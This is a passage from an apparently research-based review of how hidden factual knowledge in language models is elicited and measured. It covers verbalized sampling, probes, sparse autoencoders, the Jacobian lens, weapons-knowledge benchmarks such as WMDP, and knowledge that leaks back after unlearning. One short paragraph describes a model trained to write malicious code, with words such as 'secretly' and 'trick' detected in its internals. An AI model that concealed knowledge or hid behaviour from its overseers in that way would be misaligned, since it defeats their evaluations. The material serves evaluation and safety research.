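Fan and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't improve results when they held the total number of tokens fixed. This is compatible with the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, who held the number of answers fixed. One long piece of reasoning may use as many tokens as several short answers, and each short answer is another chance to be right. The models in Fan and colleagues' comparison also wrote out remembered information whether reasoning was on or off, so factual priming may have helped them even with reasoning off.

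### Why training can favour typical answers

Developers usually train chat models on people's ratings of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training narrows what models produce because people tend to prefer familiar text. They call this preference "typicality bias" and cite Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability as one reason to expect it.

They measured typicality by the probability $p_{\text{before}}(y)$ that a model gives to answer $y$ before such training. In their model of how people rate answers,

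$$\text{rating of } y = q(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{before}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

where $q(y)$ is the answer's real quality. If $\alpha$ is above zero, more typical answers get higher ratings than equally good but less typical ones. In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

Standard training on ratings also penalises a model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a strength $\beta$. Among equally good answers, the best solution under these two pressures is

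$$p_{\text{after}}(y) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, training has the same effect as halving the temperature. A model asked for any Manchester band then becomes much less likely to name an obscure one, though it may still contain as much information about that band as before.

The argument applies most clearly to questions with many good answers. When only one answer is right, its higher quality works against the bias. But raters who can't tell whether an obscure answer is right may not reward it, which would still leave the more typical answer with an advantage.

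Preference training may not be the main cause of narrow answers. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had successive versions of one model write poems, the diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. The first drop was larger in percentage points. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning sometimes makes answers too varied instead, depending on the model and the data.

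### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized sampling* prompts a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that the most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke, whereas a request for five jokes with probabilities makes a varied set the most typical response. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

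They also tested it on two sets of factual questions. One had 40 questions, such as "Name a US state", with at least 20 right answers each. The other had 300 questions from SimpleQA with one right answer each. The table gives averages across models.

| Prompt | Share of valid answers named in 100 responses | SimpleQA: top answer right | SimpleQA: any of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
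| Reason, then give one answer | 8% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 64% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| List with probabilities | 67% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Reason, then list with probabilities | 68% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

The measured gains are mostly in the variety of answers. Asking for a list made models name far more of the valid answers, but also asking for probabilities added only three percentage points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o named 94.1% of the valid answers when asked for a plain list and 92.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For questions with one right answer, asking for a list with probabilities raised the chance of a correct answer within five attempts by less than two percentage points, and reasoning raised it more.

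Greater variety can still help a tester find subjects to ask about. One version of the prompt requests only answers with probabilities below 10%, which might bring out less common associations. But a low stated probability can mean that an answer is obscure or that it is probably wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities for the US states, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Those probabilities measure how common an answer is, so a tester shouldn't treat them as the chance that the answer is true.

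### A worked protocol for one rare fact

A tester can combine these methods to test whether a model has stored where Oasis played their first gig. Each prompt should go in a new conversation, so that text from one can't help the model answer the next. The tester should also fix the prompts in advance and report every attempt, so that readers can allow for lucky guesses.

1. **Ask the bare question.** This gives a baseline. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"
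2. **Restore the context.** Give the model a passage about the band's early days that stops just before the name of the club.
3. **Ask in the other direction.** "Which well-known band played its first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester?"
4. **Ask for related facts first.** Have the model describe the early days of Oasis and the small clubs in Manchester at the time, then ask the bare question again.
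5. **Ask for several candidates.** Request five clubs where the band might have first played, with a probability for each.
6. **Verify outside the model.** Check the candidates and the related facts in sources such as biographies of the band or local newspapers.

As with repeated sampling, a comparison helps rule out guessing. The tester can repeat steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 for a Manchester band that first played elsewhere, and step 3 for a club where some other band started. The following results, out of 50 attempts at each prompt, are invented to show how to interpret the test.

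| Step | Result for the Oasis fact | Result for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Boardwalk: 3 | Boardwalk: 2 |
| Restored context | Boardwalk: 31 | Boardwalk: 4 |
| Other direction | Oasis: 40 | Oasis: 35 |
| Related facts first | Boardwalk: 19 | Boardwalk: 5 |
| Several candidates | Boardwalk on 36 lists | Boardwalk on 30 lists |

A tester who stopped after the bare question would conclude that the model didn't know the fact. The restored context and the related facts both provide good evidence that the model had stored a link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, because they raised the number of right answers much more for Oasis than for the other band. The reversed question provides little evidence, even though its result looks the strongest, because the model names Oasis for almost any Manchester club. The lists of candidates are also weak evidence, because the Boardwalk appears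 on most lists for either band.

The lists are more useful to a tester who doesn't know the answer. That tester can't prepare step 2 or step 3 without finding a passage or guessing a club, but steps 4 and 5 would suggest the Boardwalk as a name to look up. Once an outside source has confirmed it, the tester can try the other steps. If no source mentions the gig, the claim remains unverified even if the model repeats it many times.

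## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Most of the methods so far rely on what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations for signs of facts that it doesn't state. This seems to reveal some facts that questioning misses, but estimates of how many depend heavily on how the comparison is made. The approach also has its own frequency bias, and the tester still has to choose the right text, because activations reflect only what the model is processing at the time.

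### How a linear probe works

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. To build a probe that recognises right answers, researchers follow four steps:

1. Give the model many questions, each followed by a right or a wrong answer.
2. Record the hidden state $h$ at one layer after the model has read both.
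3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
4. Use the same $w$ and $b$ to score answers to new questions.

The probe has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it has little room to memorise facts. If the probe works on facts outside its training examples, the hidden state probably contains some information about which answers are right. That doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

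### Measuring knowledge by ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models store more facts than their outputs reveal. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for both, so they based it on ranking. A tester collects right answers and plausible wrong answers to a question and gives each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is

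$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

Suppose a tester scores five Manchester venues as answers to "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" These scores are invented:

| Candidate | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The Boardwalk (right) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
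| The International (wrong) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Band on the Wall (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| The Apollo (wrong) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **K** | **3/4 = 0.75** | **4/4 = 1** |

Pairing the Boardwalk with each wrong venue gives four pairs. The output probabilities rank the Boardwalk higher in three of them, and the probe ranks it higher in all four. Random scores would give a $K$ of 0.5 on average. By this definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if a score based on its internal computations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

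The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. They used four types of question with hard-to-guess answers: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another model graded the answers. If a model never gave the right answer, the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

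They compared the probe with three scores based on output probabilities. The first was the probability of the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), was the probability that the model would say a proposed answer was correct when asked.

### What *Inside-Out* found

The probe gave a higher average $K$ than all three output-based scores for every model and every type of question. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, because Llama's P(True) scores were relatively good.

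One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.01 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". Both Volvo answers count as right, and pairing each with the four wrong candidates gives eight pairs. The output probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. This is a clear example of a stronger association hiding a weaker one, though the word "Volvo" in the question could have helped the probe.

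For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had never answered correctly. Also requiring the right answer to have an output probability below 1% reduced the 9% to 7.2%.

Luck explains little of this. Judging by the number of graded answers, a model gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse. Ranking that many candidates at random would put the right one first less than 1% of the time.

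### A probe needs a candidate answer

A probe scores answers but doesn't produce them. Gekhman and colleagues measured how much this matters by using different methods to choose a final answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always taking the most likely next token | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
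| Highest output probability among the samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary method when it chose only among the model's own answers. It gained another 8.3 points when the researchers added the right answer where it was missing, which a tester can't do without already knowing the answer. Gemma had the largest gap by the ranking measure, but the probe raised its accuracy by only one point. A 40% gap in $K$ therefore doesn't mean that a tester with a probe will find 40% more facts.

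If the possible answers form a short list, a tester can score all of them. For the first Oasis gig, the list might be every music venue in Manchester. This would get around the model's failure to name the Boardwalk, but the tester would still have to think of the question and find a list that includes the club.

### Hidden knowledge or recall in context

The probe's success may show that recall depends on context, not that the model has an answer it can't express. To score "the Boardwalk", the researchers have to put that name in the prompt. The name may then bring out associations that the question alone didn't, just as the original passage helps models recall facts in WikiProfile. As with WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, the model might have only the reverse link, from the Boardwalk to Oasis, and use it to recognise the answer.

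This objection affects the interpretation more than the finding, because the weights must contain some link either way. But if the objection is right, a yes-or-no question might reveal the link without a probe. The probe did better than P(True), which is a score for such a question, so putting the answer in the prompt can't explain the whole gap.

The probe also had an advantage over P(True), because the researchers had trained it on 2,000 questions of the same four types. They took several precautions to keep it from learning the facts or exploiting shortcuts:

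- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question.
- They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, using a right and a wrong answer to each. This made it harder for the probe to learn only which questions the model found easy.
- They compared answers to the same question, so the probe couldn't raise its score by separating easy questions from hard ones.
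- They repeated the training with half as many questions and got almost the same performance.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe learned the tested facts from its training set, but it may have learned to prefer names written as they appear in the database. The right answers in the training set exactly matched a database entry, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce oddly worded text. The right answers that the researchers added to the test were also written as they appear in the database. A useful control would be to add a wrong name from the same database and count how often the probe ranks it first.

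Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested whether a probe could detect if a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. A probe given the conclusion without the premises still did so about 82% of the time, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. *Inside-Out* could be tested similarly by giving the model each answer without its question.

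*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes of one model's internal states. It also describes evidence that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it answers correctly. If so, probes may be least useful where a strong false association has replaced the true one.

### How much is already in the output probabilities

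Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Yet it gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the questions by that lead put a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the probe of the model's internal states.

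The model's threshold for answering "yes" was far too low. Adjusting the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the output probabilities ranked the pairs correctly 98.0% of the time and the probe 98.9%. A probe therefore added very little once the researchers used the probabilities properly.

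This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, which changing a threshold doesn't affect. P(True) is also essentially the measure Villuri and colleagues recommend, since it compares the probabilities of two possible verdicts. The two studies may differ because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a factual question requires the model to retrieve something. But the result means that a probe's advantage over a written answer is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless the probe also beats the output probabilities.

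Villuri and colleagues had a more serious criticism of studies in which models write their own answers. When they asked models to write conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The models often failed by writing fragments. Short factual answers have fewer visible clues, but comparing probes with such features is easy enough that it should be routine.

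### Right answers just below the top

A simpler method is to look for the right answer among the most likely tokens. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, measure this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ most likely tokens matches the right answer. They report that on questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% when only the top token counted and 57.9% when the top five did.

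The second figure doesn't agree with their more detailed results. These divide the questions by how popular their subjects are, and every group scored below 50% with five tokens. The percentages below are all for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia:

| | Most popular tenth | Middle group | Least popular group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with "unsure" allowed | 9.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Right answers after blocking "unsure" | 13.6 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
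| Hits@5 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Hits@100 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

Hits@k also counts far too many tokens as matches. A token needs to share only three consecutive letters with the right answer, so if the answer were "the Boardwalk", the tokens "the", "hard" and "wallet" would all count. With a hundred tokens, accidental matches must be common. This could explain why Hits@100 hardly varies with popularity, and may also help explain why Llama 3 70B got a lower Hits@100 than the much smaller Llama 3 8B on questions about books, which would be strange if the measure reflected knowledge. Tao and colleagues could estimate the number of accidental matches by comparing each list of tokens with the answer to a different question.

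The test that blocked "unsure" is better evidence. When a model was about to say it was unsure, the researchers substituted its most likely informative token and had it continue from there. On DBpedia, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 points for Llama 3 8B and by 6.7 to 11.8 points for Llama 3 70B. The larger model's accuracy roughly doubled for both popular and obscure subjects. Some right answers rank just below an expression of doubt, although forcing a model to answer also gives it more chances to guess.

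### Whether probes miss rare facts too

None of these results shows whether probes are less sensitive to rare facts than to common ones. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LUMOS*, using OLMo 2, whose full training data is public. They searched the data for names of people, places and other subjects, and took their rare subjects from names that appeared exactly once. They then had another model write multiple-choice questions from the training passages.

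They report that rare facts were 84% separable by a probe, but that the models expressed only 54% of them. If this is right, a single mention can leave a trace that a probe detects, and the gap between storage and recall extends to facts far rarer than those in WikiProfile. But an exact search would miss other spellings of a name, so some of these subjects may have appeared more than once.

The two percentages are also on different scales. The researchers wrote further questions about events after OLMo 2's release and removed any that the models could answer without options. On these questions, the probe scored about 51% for the largest model, which suggests that guessing scores about 50%. The models chose the right option 33–44% of the time. If guessing scores 50% on the probe's scale and 33% on the models', then 84% is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while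 54% is about a third of the way. A sizeable gap remains, but this adjustment is rough.

The gap narrowed as the models grew. On all the web questions from the training data, both rare and common, the probe scored 83% and the answers 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 78% and 80% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The probe's advantage also shrank with model size in the logic experiments. Large models still have recall failures, as the WikiProfile results show, but the evidence that probes detect more knowledge than questions do comes mostly from small models. Probes may add less in the models that people use most.

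### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder can find patterns without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of building blocks called features, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{training minimises the average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

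Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $a_i \ge 0$ is how active it is. The last term penalises activity, so most features are inactive on any given token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and work out what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In principle, this could reveal a concept that no tester had thought to ask about.

However, the training method favours common concepts. It minimises the average error over many tokens, so a feature that helps with one token in a thousand reduces that error a thousand times as much as one that helps equally with one token in a million. If the number of features is limited, rare concepts are likely to have none.

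Inspecting a model's internal states can miss knowledge that a simple question reveals. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them in an autoencoder with 34 million features. They also found that rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders.

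A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The model may represent a borough by combining more general features, such as one for London and one for local government. Finding a feature for the Boardwalk also wouldn't show that the model links the club to Oasis, because a feature usually represents a single item and most facts connect two.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

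Anthropic researchers investigated which internal representations a model can report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

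The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden state at the same or a later position, averaged over 1,000 texts. "Norm" is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. Ranking the tokens by score gives a list of words the model is ready to use, even if it doesn't write them.

For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. A tester could therefore sometimes use the lens to see the middle step of a two-hop question, which the answer alone wouldn't show.

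The representations that the lens detects account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's hidden states, but they have the most influence on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representation of each of various concepts into the part that the lens detects, which holds about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the part that the lens detects with that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

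A model can use information without having it ready to report. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and changing those numbers changed the model's answer.

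This limits what a tester can conclude from an empty readout. Gurnee and colleagues include one-step factual recall among the tasks a model can do without the representations the lens detects. A model asked about Oasis might therefore retrieve the Boardwalk directly, with no useful sign of it in the lens beforehand. Nothing in a prompt about something else would lead the model to retrieve it.

The lens probably favours common concepts too. Its basic form covers only words that are single tokens, as common words usually are, while unusual names are usually split into several. The researchers describe extensions for longer names. Much of the 90% or more of activity outside the lens may be routine information, such as parts of speech, and the experiments didn't count how many facts it contains, so the figure doesn't measure hidden facts.

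### Facts that training teaches a model to conceal

A model may also withhold a fact because someone trained it to, which is different from failing to recall a rare one. Internal methods show some promise for detecting this kind of concealment. The Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But training had reinforced that behaviour, so it may have left a much stronger trace than a fact the model saw once. This result is therefore little reason to expect the same method to find rare knowledge.

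## What this means for tests of dangerous knowledge

Before releasing a new model, many developers test whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The part of this testing that measures what the model knows has the same weaknesses as other elicitation tests. Those weaknesses matter more here because the danger may depend on a few particular facts, while test scores are mostly averages. Scores can also be too high if a model guesses correctly or picks up clues in the answers.

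### How developers test

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a widely used public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry, and others on cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, such as its prerequisites. Amazon used WMDP to test two of its recent models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 84% on biology and 66% on chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports about 82% and 71% for a later model.

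Other tests use harder questions that specialists wrote. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on WMDP's chemistry questions and on four biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation:

| Test | Questions | What the model has to do | Beam | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | Pick one of four options | 62.4% | not given |
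| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Select every true statement | 48.5% | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | Select every true statement | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Select every true statement | 61.0% | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Write an answer | 37.9% | 14% |

The virology figure is the experts' score on those questions. SecureBio describes the other three as scores above a typical expert's, and in at least two cases the experts answered only questions in their own areas.

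Long tasks test whether a model can use its knowledge. In two tasks from a SecureBio benchmark, a model works on a computer for up to two and a half hours, writing code and checking its results. Developers also run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people who lack the relevant training. In Amazon's study of Nova 2.0 Lite, which had nearly 800 participants, the model stayed below Amazon's threshold for serious risk but gave meaningful help with the radiological part. Amazon added safeguards in response.

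### What the questions leave out

WMDP's developers removed sensitive information before release because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would itself be dangerous. SecureBio's virology test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the marking scheme for Reflection's uplift study left out several key items so that nobody could use it as a guide. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the more dangerous a fact is, the less likely it is to appear in a test that many people can read.

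Private tests can include more, but they still depend on what their writers think of. For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, biosecurity experts chose the topics they considered most likely to be misused. At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP chemistry question. That should catch badly worded questions and wrong answers, but it can't reveal which questions are missing. If the same facts come easily to different specialists, adding reviewers won't help much.

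Choosing questions at random would avoid this bias, but a random sample can easily miss one critical fact. Suppose a field contains 10,000 facts and a model can produce 80% of them when asked. A tester who draws 400 at random has about a 95% chance of getting a score between 76% and 84%, so the sample estimates the model's overall score well. But if a dangerous procedure fails without one particular fact, the sample has only a 4% chance of including it. Two models that differ only in whether they can produce that fact have true scores 0.01 percentage points apart, and the sample would usually contain no question on which they differ.

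The average is also a poor guide to obscure facts as a group. If 100 of the 10,000 facts are obscure, a model that can produce only 30% of those and 80.5% of the rest would still average 80%. The sample would include about four obscure facts, too few to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 80%.

A high average doesn't show that a model has everything a procedure requires, either. If the procedure depends on ten facts and the model produces each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it produces all ten only 11% of the time.

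A tester could instead choose questions by how much each fact matters. This is the best way to find a critical fact that someone has already identified, but it makes the test depend on experts' choices again. WMDP is neither a random sample nor a list of the most critical facts, and it excludes any fact that its developers consider too sensitive to publish.

### Right answers without the question

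Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. The models chose the right option 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

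Memorised answers can't explain all of this, because the training data for one of the three models reportedly ended before WMDP's release. But some of the 405 may reflect real knowledge. If only one option is a true statement, a model with knowledge of biology can pick it without the question. The count is therefore better evidence that the questions are easy to answer indirectly than that the models have no relevant knowledge.

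O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions to make a more robust set of 868. Subtracting the removed questions implies that the three models would still get 27% to 34% of the rest right from the options alone, which is much closer to chance. The researchers then compared two of their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove documents containing terms associated with biological threats. On labelled examples, this filter caught about 98% of the relevant documents.

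| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model had seen few documents on these topics, yet it got almost half of the 405 questions right. Under the usual correction for guessing, which subtracts 25% and divides by 75%, the model would know 20% of the full set. It may have worked out some answers from general biology, but clues in the options probably account for much of its score. For the unfiltered model, the same correction gives 37% on the full set and 24% on the remaining questions. That drop is larger than the clues alone would cause, because removing questions that three models got right also removes easy ones.

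In another version of the test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. Filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this version. A tester who used only the ordinary version, which shows the options together, could conclude that filtering had left a fair amount of knowledge in place.

These clues matter less for ranking models than for deciding whether a model is safe. If all models use them about equally, the ranking will be roughly right even though every score is too high. But a developer who uses a fixed score as a danger threshold needs to know how high a model can score without the dangerous knowledge.

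### Formats that understate knowledge

SecureBio's three tests that require models to select every true statement are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Each question has between four and ten statements, so a random non-empty selection is right about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. But a model gets no credit for a partly right answer. If it judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 66% of the four-statement questions right and only 35% of the ten-statement ones. A model that scores 52% may therefore know much more than half of the material.

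Refusals can also look like ignorance. On those three tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers and didn't report how many there were. On World-Class Biology it counted them separately, and Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Excluding refusals raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%, so the effect is probably small for this model, but it could be much larger for a model that refuses more often.

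For WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection compared the probabilities that Beam gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after each question. This is the benchmark's standard method, and it makes models easy to compare. But Beam had no chance to reason first, which may have lowered its score, and seeing the options may have raised it, so it isn't clear whether the score of 62.4% overstates or understates what Beam has stored.

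Reflection ran each of the four biology tests three times at the highest available reasoning effort and reported the average, which is the right figure for typical performance. To find out whether a model can ever produce an answer, a tester would want to know how often at least one run succeeded. Reflection did report this for the long tasks. On the easier task, Beam succeeded in 82% of completed attempts but solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. On the harder one, its average score was 27.9%, and the average of its best scores on each problem was 51.6%. These tasks require skill as well as knowledge, so the gap doesn't measure failed recall.

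Written answers can be accurate but incomplete. To test Nova Premier, the contractor Nemesys Insights selected 120 biology prompts, none of which repeated a WMDP question, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly avoided another 18%. Krishna and colleagues report that its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. As with partial recall on ElephantBench, the scores don't show whether the model lacked the missing information, failed to recall it or withheld it.

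### What many samples show after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Studies of unlearning are useful here because researchers know which facts the model had, and can test whether a model that appears not to know something really doesn't. In many of these studies, researchers have judged success by the model's single most likely answer to each question.

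Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled many answers instead. Their measure is

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of the $j$th answer. If an answer scores 1 when it gives the fact away and 0 when it doesn't, leak@k is pass@k averaged over the questions. One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The researchers compared models that had learned the authors' biographies and then unlearned some of them with a model trained again without those biographies. The table shows how often at least one answer gave the fact away.

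| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained again without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

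Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The last row is a reason to doubt that this test supports such a broad claim. The model in that row never saw the facts, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once. Lucky guesses must explain part of this, since some questions, such as those about an author's field, have a limited number of plausible answers. Grading mistakes could explain another part. A grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers would pass 72% of questions at least once in 128 attempts, if its mistakes were independent.

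The better measure is how far an unlearned model scores above the model that never had the facts. With 128 answers, GradDiff scores 21 percentage points above that model and NPO 12, so both methods probably failed to remove some of the knowledge. LoUK and BLUR-NPO score slightly below it, so this comparison shows no sign of remaining knowledge.

A model trained with RULE, the researchers' own method, answers correctly far less often than a model with no knowledge would by guessing. RULE must have taught the model either to stop giving real answers to these questions or to avoid the right ones. Avoiding the right answers would require some information about which ones they are, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge.

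The same problem affects the test with news articles. The answer to one question was 669, the number of a Polish bus route that had replaced route 666. A model that had never seen the article gave that answer at least once in 64 attempts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested two unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. After one, the model's written answers revealed almost nothing under narrow sampling settings, but more with repeated attempts under broader ones. After the other, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, close to chance, however many times the researchers asked. That model's written answers were gibberish, and when the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it over 90% of the time. It had lost the ability to answer such questions normally, so its score is poor evidence of what knowledge remained in its weights.

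The WMDP test had no comparison model trained without the relevant facts, so nobody can tell how much of the rise after the first method came from guessing. The problem is severe for multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses at a question would include the right answer 90% of the time. The written answers are better evidence, but they also need a comparison model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could serve as a guide for building one.

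*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling recovered knowledge from most unlearned models in another 2025 study. This finding agrees with the results for GradDiff and NPO and, like them, needs a comparison.

### Related facts that survive unlearning

A fact can also remain available through other facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, chose 200 encyclopedia facts that a model knew and applied five unlearning methods to two small models. They then used yes-or-no questions to find related facts that the model still accepted, following chains of up to three links. A separate language model rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly these facts implied the one that unlearning should have removed. Effectiveness was the average fall in this rating:

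$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{average of } \frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}$$

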